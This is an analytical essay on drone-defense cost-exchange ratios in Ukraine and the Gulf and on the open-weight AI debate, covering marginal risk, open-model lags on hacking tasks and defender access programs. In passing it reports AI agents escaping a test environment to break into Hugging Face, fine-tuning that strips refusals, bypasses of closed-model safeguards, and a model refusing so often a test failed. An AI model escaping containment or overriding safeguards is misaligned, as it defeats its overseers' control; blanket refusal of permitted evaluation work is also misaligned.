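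Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025, to 80.2 percent in December. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming could still stop nearly half the Geran drones in some night attacks. But a drone that uses a camera to find both its route and its target has no satellite or pilot signal to jam, so defenders have to physically hit it.

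Ukraine increasingly used interceptor drones, small aircraft that crews steer into incoming drones. Ukrainian officials say the country made more than 100,000 of them in 2025 and that they succeed more than 60 percent of the time, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Kossov reports that the overall interception rate recovered to 90 percent in March 2026, and The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* reports that it peaked at around 95 percent in May.

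### What it costs to stop a hundred drones

The usual measure of whether a defense is affordable is the cost-exchange ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = defender's cost per attack stopped ÷ attacker's cost per attack

Above 1, the defender spends more to stop each drone than the attacker spent to send one.

Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates a price of $35,000 per drone, so the attack costs $3.5 million. The defender sends two $3,000 interceptors at each drone, and each interceptor has an independent 60 percent chance of success. Both miss 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so on average the defender stops 84 drones and 16 get through. The interceptors cost $600,000, or about $7,100 per drone stopped, which is about 0.2 times the price of a drone.

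The table compares this with missiles. The Irish Times' *‘It’s not sustainable’* (2026) gives the price of a Sidewinder, which fighter jets carry, and Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026) gives the price of a Patriot, which crews fire from the ground. The 90 percent success rate for both missiles is invented.

| Defense against 100 drones | Cost | Drones that get through | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
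| Two interceptor drones each, at $3,000 | $600,000 | 16 | 0.2 |
| One Sidewinder each, at $485,000 | $48.5 million | 10 | 15 |
| One Patriot each, at $3.9 million | $390 million | 10 | 124 |

The drone's price is uncertain. The Kyiv Independent gives estimates as low as $20,000 for a Russian-made Shahed, but hacked documents show Iran and Russia negotiating prices of $193,000 to $290,000 earlier in the war. The Patriot's ratio would still be about 15 at $290,000 per drone, and the interceptor drone's would still be below 0.4 at $20,000. Across this whole price range, interceptor drones are affordable and Patriots are not.

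The ratio leaves out some of the defender's costs. Interceptor drones need trained crews, radar or microphones to detect attacks, and software to direct each crew to a target. The defender has to pay for these across the whole area it wants to protect, even when nobody is attacking.

A low ratio also doesn't show that a defense is sufficient, because it doesn't include the damage done by the remaining drones. If each of the 16 destroys a transformer worth $2 million, the defender loses $32 million despite the low ratio. If crews have time to see which drones are left, they can send one more interceptor at each for $48,000 in total. On average, that would stop about ten of them and save $19 million worth of equipment.

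A valuable target can also justify an interceptor that costs far more than the drone. Firing a $3.9 million Patriot to save a $2 million transformer makes no financial sense, but firing one to save a $500 million power station does, and few people would refuse to fire one to save an occupied apartment building. Some drones aren't worth stopping. Israel often lets attacks land in open areas to save interceptors, according to Middle East Eye.

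### Russia's switch to jets

In the summer of 2026, Russia attacked Ukraine with jet-powered drones that were too fast for many of Ukraine's interceptor drones. The propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at up to about 185 kilometers per hour, while the new jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600 respectively. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) count about 350 launches of jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July in *A war of drones*.

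An Iranian-made jet version had appeared in Ukraine by January 2024, giving the country about two and a half years of warning, or what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. An engineer told The Kyiv Independent that his team had used the warning to build faster prototypes, but the first jet-powered interceptor entered service only on August 21. By then, Russia was already making an estimated 3,000 jet drones a month.

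The autumn figures come from Ukrainian officials. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the figures for September and December, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine) gives those for October, and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives those for late November.

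| Period in 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Other drones stopped | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Not given | President Zelensky |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed forces |
| November 22–28 | 77% | 91% | General Staff |
| Early December | 80% | 95–100% | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi |

This is a fast recovery, but the number of drones that got past the defenses didn't fall at first. Russia launched 2,730 jet drones in September, and Ukraine failed to stop about 1,230 of them. Based on the October rates, Russia launched about 3,900 that month, and Ukraine failed to stop about 1,330. Ukraine stopped a larger share in October, but more got through because Russia launched more.

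The defense looks even worse when compared with its record in spring. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May, so a 95 percent interception rate would have left fewer than 400. In October it launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones, and about 1,600 were not shot down. The two counts may treat decoys differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Officials also have reason to present the defense as successful. Some of the drones that were not shot down may have crashed without hitting a target.

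Stopping jet drones has also been expensive. F-16s account for 40 percent of the jet drones Ukraine shoots down, and Drapatyi said that air-to-air missiles were in short supply. Until faster interceptor drones arrive in large numbers, stopping many of the jet drones will cost closer to the table's figure for a Sidewinder than to its figure for an interceptor. The engineer said that his new prototypes cost little more than the old models, while jet drones cost Russia much more than propeller ones. If he is right, Ukraine can make the defense affordable again, but only several months after the jet attacks began.

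### Interceptors in the war with Iran

Richer defenders faced drone attacks in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, Iran retaliated against the Gulf states, mostly with Shahed drones. By March 8 the United Arab Emirates had detected 1,422 drones and intercepted 1,342, or 94 percent, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Drones that got through in the Gulf still hit military bases, energy plants and civilian buildings. The Emirates then published less detail, so it is harder to tell whether the interception rate held.

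The Gulf states had prepared mainly for ballistic missiles and relied on fighter jets to stop drones. An F-16 costs more than $25,000 an hour to fly, about the price of a cheap Shahed drone, not counting the weapons it fires. One estimate in Military Times (2026) is that the Gulf states may have spent $20 to $28 on defensive fire for every dollar Iran spent on drones. Crowded skies also increased the risk of friendly fire, and Kuwait's air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

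Interceptor drones were an affordable defense before the war, but the Gulf states, which could easily have paid for them, didn't have enough in March 2026. Ukraine was already receiving almost 950 a day in December 2025. The United States said it had sent 10,000 to the Gulf region, and Ukraine sent advisers.

Expensive interceptors can run out even when a government has the money to replace them. Small Wars Journal, summarizing a CSIS study, reports that the United States had 2,330 of its newest Patriot missiles before the war and fired 1,060 to 1,430 in the first 39 days. The manufacturer makes only about 600 a year, so each day of fighting, at about 31 missiles a day, used up 19 days of production. It plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030.

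Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors were left by July. He judges the defense largely successful because the attacks did not diminish American and allied operations, though they caused casualties and extensive damage to bases. He also says the shortage may force commanders to take more risks with later attacks.

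Outside estimates of secret stockpiles can change a lot. In April, CSIS estimated that the United States had used at least 190 of its 360 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude and cost $15.5 million each. That would have left at most 170, but by late July CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 remained, according to Army Times (2026).

Drones caused only part of these shortages. Gulf forces fired Patriots mostly at missiles, and used them against drones only when everything else had failed. The war is therefore good evidence that a defense built on expensive interceptors can run short of them within weeks, but weaker evidence that cheap drones alone can cause such a shortage.

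Tom Karako of CSIS thinks critics pay too much attention to the cost of each interception. He argues that war is always expensive, and that the important questions are whether a country can afford it and how quickly it can stop the launches. "You cannot sit and play catch indefinitely," he said. His argument is strong for the United States and Israel, which could bomb Iranian launch sites. It is much weaker for a country that can't reach the attacker's factories, or for a city whose attacker nobody has identified.

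### Lasers, microwaves and barriers

A laser could solve the problem of running out of missiles, because it needs only electricity. Israel has used one against Iranian drones. Each interception is expected to cost "almost zero", although the device itself is expensive. The main limits are time and weather, because the beam has to stay on one drone until it burns through part of it, and cloud, fog or dust weakens the beam.

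Suppose a laser has a range of 5 kilometers and needs 5 seconds to destroy each drone. A group of Geran-2s flying straight toward it takes about 97 seconds to cover that distance, so the laser can destroy up to 19 of them. Geran-4s take 36 seconds, so it can destroy up to 7. An attacker can overwhelm the laser by sending more drones at once or using faster ones, even though each shot costs almost nothing.

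High-power microwaves damage electronics and can hit many drones at once. In a demonstration in August 2025, a weapon made by the American company Epirus disabled 49 small drones with one pulse. Microwaves also work against drones with onboard guidance, because the AI runs on a chip that the pulse can damage. But current weapons have a short range, so a city would need many of them, and the pulse can damage the defender's own equipment. A demonstration against small drones on a known course is also weak evidence of how well the weapon would stop a fast jet carrying a large warhead.

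Physical barriers work no matter how a drone is guided. Ukraine has hung nets over roads near the front, where they can catch or set off an FPV drone before it reaches a vehicle. A net won't stop a Geran, which carries a warhead of 50 to 90 kilograms, so Ukraine has built walls and concrete shelters around some transformers. These limit the damage from fragments and some direct hits, but no country can build them over every street and substation.

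### Who lacks protection

A country can concentrate its defenses around a few valuable places, but people elsewhere remain exposed. In *The Geography of Coercion*, CSIS finds that most of the reported damage in Ukraine is in the east and southeast, and that Russia uses winter attacks to strain power and heating. When a drone hits a power station, homes far from the strike also lose heat.

Russian attacks killed 534 civilians in Ukraine in October 2026, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The toll was 95 percent higher than a year earlier, according to UN figures that Fenbert cites, although Ukraine stopped three quarters of that month's Shahed-type drones. Drones didn't cause all of the increase, since Russia also used heavy bombs and ballistic missiles. Ukraine stopped only 8 percent of the ballistic missiles between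 September and November, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

Distance from the front is no longer reliable protection. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several air bases, including one more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Border radar couldn't have detected the attack, because the drones took off near their targets. A terrorist group could copy the method on a smaller scale against a stadium or a power station.

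Airports are hard to protect even in peacetime. In December 2018, reported drone sightings at London's Gatwick Airport disrupted about 1,000 flights. Nobody was hurt, and the police never found whoever was responsible. A jammer can interfere with the navigation and communications of passenger jets, and a missile that misses can cause damage where it lands. The safest response is often to close the runway, but this achieves much of what the drone's operator wanted.

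Individuals have the least protection. In 2021, attackers used explosive drones against the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. A judge or journalist who receives threats has no radar, no guards and usually no legal right to use a jammer. A $3,000 interceptor would be affordable, but someone would have to be watching the sky above that person's house when the drone arrived.

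### Rules for autonomous weapons

Because technical defenses leave so many people exposed, many governments want to regulate the weapons themselves. They have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and normally decides by consensus. In 1995, the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies depended on them.

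The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty during the November 2026 conference in Geneva. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate one within a year. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

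The conference ended on November 21 after Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Governments instead asked experts to develop rules "by consensus," so any member can still block the outcome. The work will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Drone warfare is changing much faster than these talks. Russia went from about 350 jet drones a month in June to about 3,900 in October.

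Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting drones wouldn't show which ones can operate without a pilot, because a software update can add that ability. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone operating without a communications link may leave no video or operator's log, so investigators would struggle to prove that no person had approved an attack. A treaty could still help by clarifying which commander is responsible and by discouraging governments from automating decisions they would rather leave to people.

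A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the attacks described here. A Geran drone flying to coordinates that a Russian officer entered before launch doesn't choose its own target, so the treaty might not apply to it. Russia also deliberately attacks civilians even though international law already forbids it.

Export controls on parts could affect drones with or without autonomy, and a government could enforce them without inspecting anyone's software. Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones use Chinese jet engines, and other Gerans have carried Chinese antennas and modems. But Russian factories have repeatedly replaced one supplier's parts with another's or with their own, so export controls would probably slow production rather than end it.

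## How the argument is used in the debate over open-weight models

Anyone with an internet connection can download the weights of an open AI model, whereas customs officers may stop a drone engine at a border. People who want developers to publish weights often rely on the symmetry argument. They reason that if a capability helps defenders at least as much as attackers, everyone should have it.

### From "defenders benefit too" to "release the weights"

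That conclusion doesn't follow directly, because defenders can also use a closed model. The argument needs several more steps:

1. A capable model helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.
2. Defenders gain more from open weights than from access to a closed model.
3. This extra gain is at least as large as what attackers gain from open weights.
4. Defenders put the model to use before attackers do.
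5. Therefore publishing the weights does not raise expected harm.

To see why the first premise isn't enough, suppose a developer offers a closed model to vetted defenders, who use it to prevent 60 attacks a year. A few criminals get past the developer's monitoring and carry out 10 extra attacks, for a net reduction of 50. If the developer publishes the weights instead, defenders prevent 75 attacks and criminals carry out 40 extra ones, for a net reduction of 35. Publishing the weights still prevents more attacks than it enables, but it results in 15 more attacks a year than keeping the model closed.

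The result depends on how well closed access serves defenders. If the developer turned away most of the defenders who applied, the rest might prevent only 20 attacks with the closed model, and publishing it would be safer. Much of the debate is therefore about the quality of closed access and how quickly attackers and defenders can act.

### The case for publishing

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favor of open models. TIME reported that he expected openness to reduce accidental harm because outsiders can inspect and improve a model. He also argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large companies can keep deliberate misuse by criminals in check because they can run the models on far more computers.

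Whether more computing power is enough depends on how defenders can use it. Suppose a government has 1,000 times as much as a criminal gang but has 10,000 clinics to protect. If it divides its computers evenly, each clinic gets a tenth of what the gang can use against it. If all the clinics run the same records program, the government can use all its computers to search that program for flaws once, although each clinic still has to install the fixes. Zuckerberg's argument fits a clinic less well than it fits a company like Meta, which can filter posts for all its users at once.

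Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, replied in TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent." A government can use its computers to attack dissidents or a weaker neighbor, and the defense Zuckerberg describes would not protect those victims.

In July 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made a more detailed case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more AI chips, and can check software before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more reason to adopt AI quickly, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organization with older methods. He adds that attackers had been able to use AI for fraudulent messages for several years, but this had not completely transformed their operations.

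These points mostly support wide access to closed models. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models, because the companies that run them monitor users and block abuse. He therefore wants defenders to have the best closed models, which would give them "an unfair advantage." Publishing the weights of those models would remove much of that advantage.

Saxe's case for open weights rests on a different danger, which is that democracies could come to depend on models under the Chinese government's indirect control. He asks readers to imagine that 80 percent of AI use in democracies runs on such models, and that they carry out commands on companies' servers. He accepts that stronger American open models would help attackers but considers this a much smaller risk. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight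 models are now Chinese, and argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

Saxe doesn't estimate the size of either risk, so his comparison of them is a judgment. It could justify publishing even if attackers gained more than defenders, so it isn't a symmetry argument. His observation that AI had caused no crisis was fair on July 1, but the NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

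### Hugging Face's defense and the hospital's

The best example in favor of open weights comes from the summer of 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

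Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concludes from this kind of defense that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated. He replied that attackers move faster than defenders because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

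The case is good evidence that an open model can be more useful to a defender than a closed one. But the closed models failed because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. A developer could fix that by approving defenders before an emergency and giving them a version with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face is also an AI company whose staff know how to run a large model on their own computers, so its success shows little about what a hospital could do with the same model.

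Some evidence suggests that criminals notice new models quickly. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen people in Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, about two and a half months after the release. If the two are connected, attackers took longer to adopt the model than the one week Papadatos gives, but far less time than an average hospital takes to install a fix.

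### What a developer gives up for good

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, strengthen safeguards and withdraw the model. Even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter in favor of open weights, acknowledges that developers lose control of published models.

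Training a model to refuse harmful requests provides little lasting protection, because people can train the refusals out again. The blog jyn.dev describes a group that did this to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai. The group reported that its version refused no requests in a test covering crimes such as hacking and bomb-making. In SaferAI's tests, even the unaltered GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

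Safeguards on closed models also fail. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. The developers can fix these weaknesses for every user at once, although some harm may occur before they do.

The power to withdraw a model can hurt defenders too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Any security team that relied on them lost access overnight. Nobody can take away a model that a team has already downloaded, which AISI counts among the benefits of open weights.

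### Marginal risk and release decisions

To judge whether a release is worth these losses, people need to know what it would add to the tools attackers already have. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this marginal risk. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then establishes how much harm people can already do without open models and how well existing defenses work. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add to the harm, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

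"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed how much risk open models add beyond existing technology, and reached different answers for different kinds of misuse. It judged that the open models of the time added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. It found that open image generators had already added considerably to the harm from sexual images made without the subject's consent. The test therefore doesn't always favor release, and its results can go out of date. By October 2026, researchers could use an open model to turn Mozilla's unreleased fixes into working attacks on Firefox.

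The result also depends on what other companies have published. Once Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, another developer could publish an equally capable model and add little to what attackers could do. Most of the marginal risk comes from the first release of a new capability. But small increases add up, even if no single release looks alarming. If seven successive releases each make attackers 10 percent more effective, attackers end up almost twice as effective as before.

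US policy in 2024 reflected this thinking. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. NTIA also considered that rival countries might use American models to improve their armed forces. Saxe and Hedlin, writing two years later, worry more about Americans using Chinese models.

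### Policy in 2026

The United States now has a voluntary review of the most capable new models, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models made by US companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). In August, the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so outsiders couldn't check its terms. Axios reported that month that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

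China is moving toward more control over open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-level approach in which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, would need a security review for more advanced ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside the country.

On October 16, 2026, Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would prohibit exports of AI technology for writing malicious software and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. The public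 could comment until November 15. Exporters already have to register certain transfers, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The Chinese proposal covers the transfer of a model itself but exempts foreigners who use it over the internet. The US directive in June did almost the opposite, restricting access to a hosted model that its developer could still monitor. If the aim is to prevent misuse, China's distinction makes more sense, because a developer can cut off users of a hosted model but can't recall a copy it has transferred. Both governments also want to protect their companies and military advantage, so neither policy is purely a response to misuse. China's rules would not cover technology that is already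 public, including the GLM-5.3 weights that people have downloaded.

### How far open models are behind

While the best open model is weaker than the best closed one, defenders with access to the closed model have time to prepare. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open model and finding the first closed model that performed as well:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

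AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. There it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

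Epoch AI made its estimate in October 2026 with the newer GLM-5.3. The estimate combines about fifteen sets of tests into one score. Most of these tests measure how well a model can build exploits, as Epoch AI explains in an article on Mythos Preview. Two other estimates give similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models. Lyptus Research, whose work The Decoder describes, rated models by how long their hacking tasks would take a person.

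| Who measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, from EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, from The Decoder | Open models in general | 5.7 months |

The estimates are close enough to support a rough figure of four to seven months, but each test has limitations. AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with defenders, so it trusts the short tasks more. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Epoch AI's score is less informative about parts of an attack other than building an exploit.

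A more serious limit is that these figures measure past lags. In April 2026 defenders needed to know how long an open model would take to match Mythos Preview. They could not infer this from GLM-5.2's four-month lag behind Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview was a much bigger advance than earlier models. *How far behind are open models?* discusses this difference between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps.

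In July, US and UK government researchers tested the open model Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks, and it never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, publishing the weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same tasks, it completed 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, so the defenders' lead on this test had almost disappeared.

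The lag also doesn't reflect differences in price. By AISI's estimate, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Defenders can save money in the same way, but cheaper searches for vulnerabilities don't help a hospital install patches.

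### Whether four to seven months is enough

The lag is an adaptation buffer only for defenders who can finish their work within it. The table assumes that someone uses a closed model to find a flaw on the day the model is released, and that attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as a matching open model is released. The small firm's figures are invented. The other figures combine Anthropic's reported two-week average for patching a serious flaw with the installation times for Microsoft's managed updates and for hospitals.

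| Defender | Time needed | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer: patch in 14 days, installed 11 days later | 25 days | Ready 95 days early | Ready 185 days early |
| Small firm: volunteer patches after 150 days, firm installs 30 days later | 180 days | Exposed for 60 days | Ready 30 days early |
| Hospital: patch in 14 days, installed 471 days later | 485 days | Exposed for 365 days | Exposed for 275 days |

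Which of the two lags applies matters only for the small firm. With either lag, the office computer is safe and the hospital is exposed for most of a year. To be ready within four months, the hospital would have to install the patch in 106 days instead of 471.

The assumptions favor defenders. Nobody finds every flaw on the first day, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November. But attackers also need time to learn a new tool and choose targets.

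A post on jyn.dev concludes from the short lag that governments should pay for installing fixes, especially at hospitals and in local government, because finding flaws is becoming cheap. It argues that banning GLM-5.3 Flash would probably achieve little, since people would share the file anyway and another laboratory would soon publish something as good. This is a strong objection to banning a model that is already public, but a weaker one to delaying the first release of a new capability, because a delay gives defenders more time to prepare.

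### Early access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give defenders the benefits of a powerful model without publishing it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Anthropic began Project Glasswing with a few large technology companies. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models spread. By August 2026, it was adding Mythos 5 to its own security product and planned to add it to other companies' defensive tools.

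In October Anthropic opened a larger program with three levels, described in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026):

| Level | What members may do | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigate break-ins, analyze malicious software | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before |
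| Red Team | Also carry out authorized test attacks | Organizations only |
| Specialized | Test systems such as power grids and flight control, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government |

Under these rules, a company in Hugging Face's position could apply for the Defense level before an attack and have a closed model available to investigate it.

OpenAI runs a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of a specialized model. OpenAI's action plan, published in April, is based on the view that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay limited to a few groups. TechInformed reports that OpenAI therefore plans to extend access to state and local governments and smaller infrastructure providers.

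Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, so early access clearly helped them search. It is less clear how many people this made safer, because the figure doesn't show how many fixes were installed.

These programs leave out several kinds of defender. A talented student who has never reported a flaw doesn't qualify for the Defense level as a researcher, and an independent tester can't join the Red Team level. An electricity company in a country that the US government distrusts may have little chance of joining the Specialized level. A village school could be eligible for some access but has nobody to apply for it or use it.

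Open weights would help the student and perhaps the foreign electricity company, but they would do much less for the school. According to jyn.dev, running GLM-5.3 Flash takes roughly $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware, and the school would also need someone who could interpret the results and repair its systems. It would benefit more from a supplier that used a model, open or closed, to secure the software the school already has. The premise that defenders gain more from open weights is therefore most plausible for skilled people whom closed programs reject, and least plausible for organizations without skilled staff.

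Private vetting also gives a few companies a lot of power. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever built. Zuckerberg renewed his case for open models in August 2026 partly on these grounds, objecting to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). Concern about this power is a serious reason to want independent oversight of access programs, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights would reduce attacks.

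### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a different compromise with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and gave selected security partners controlled access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It published the weights two weeks later. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws.

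A two-week delay is very short compared with the time repairs take. A maintainer who received a report on the first day and needed the average two weeks to write a patch would finish just as the weights came out, and users would still have to install the patch. The delay could have protected people from flaws that the partners found and fixed immediately, but it covers only about 3 percent of the time an average hospital takes to install an update. Strengthening the model's safeguards during the delay also had limited value, since anyone could remove them after the release.

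OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that view, as Hugging Face does in the opposite one.

A longer delay could be more useful if the developer tied it to progress in defense. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how open to make each model based on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer whose model finds software flaws might wait to publish it until maintainers had repaired most of the serious flaws the model found in widely used programs. This would help only if other developers waited too. Otherwise, a rival could publish a similar model right away, and the first developer would lose customers without protecting anyone.

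### Why the answer may differ for biology

Open weights could be acceptable for cybersecurity without being acceptable for biology. AISI warns against applying the lag it measured for open models to other abilities. Even if open models were as far behind in biology, defenders would benefit less from the delay. Mozilla can use six months of early access to repair its browser, but a vaccine developer can't start work on a virus that nobody has designed yet.

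Open weights also help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can use a downloaded model to find and fix flaws in its own code, but a city can't use one to find and fix its residents' vulnerabilities to unknown viruses. Its best protections, such as masks and cleaner air, don't depend on who can download a model. Vaccine researchers could benefit from open models, but they are few enough that a developer could vet them and give them access to a closed model instead.

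A weak point in the case for restriction in biology is the lack of evidence that current models would let novices make a weapon. Judging by the 2025 laboratory trial alone, the marginal risk of publishing a similar model was probably small. But SaferAI has since found that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. If a new trial found a large effect, the developer of a closed model could block dangerous requests the next day, but the developer of an open model could do nothing about the copies people already had.

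Biology may also allow a safeguard that survives release. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge but kept their general abilities, and they were hard to retrain even with 300 million tokens of text on the subject. This method would be difficult to apply to hacking, because finding software flaws takes largely the same skill as writing good software. Even in biology the protection is incomplete, since the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.
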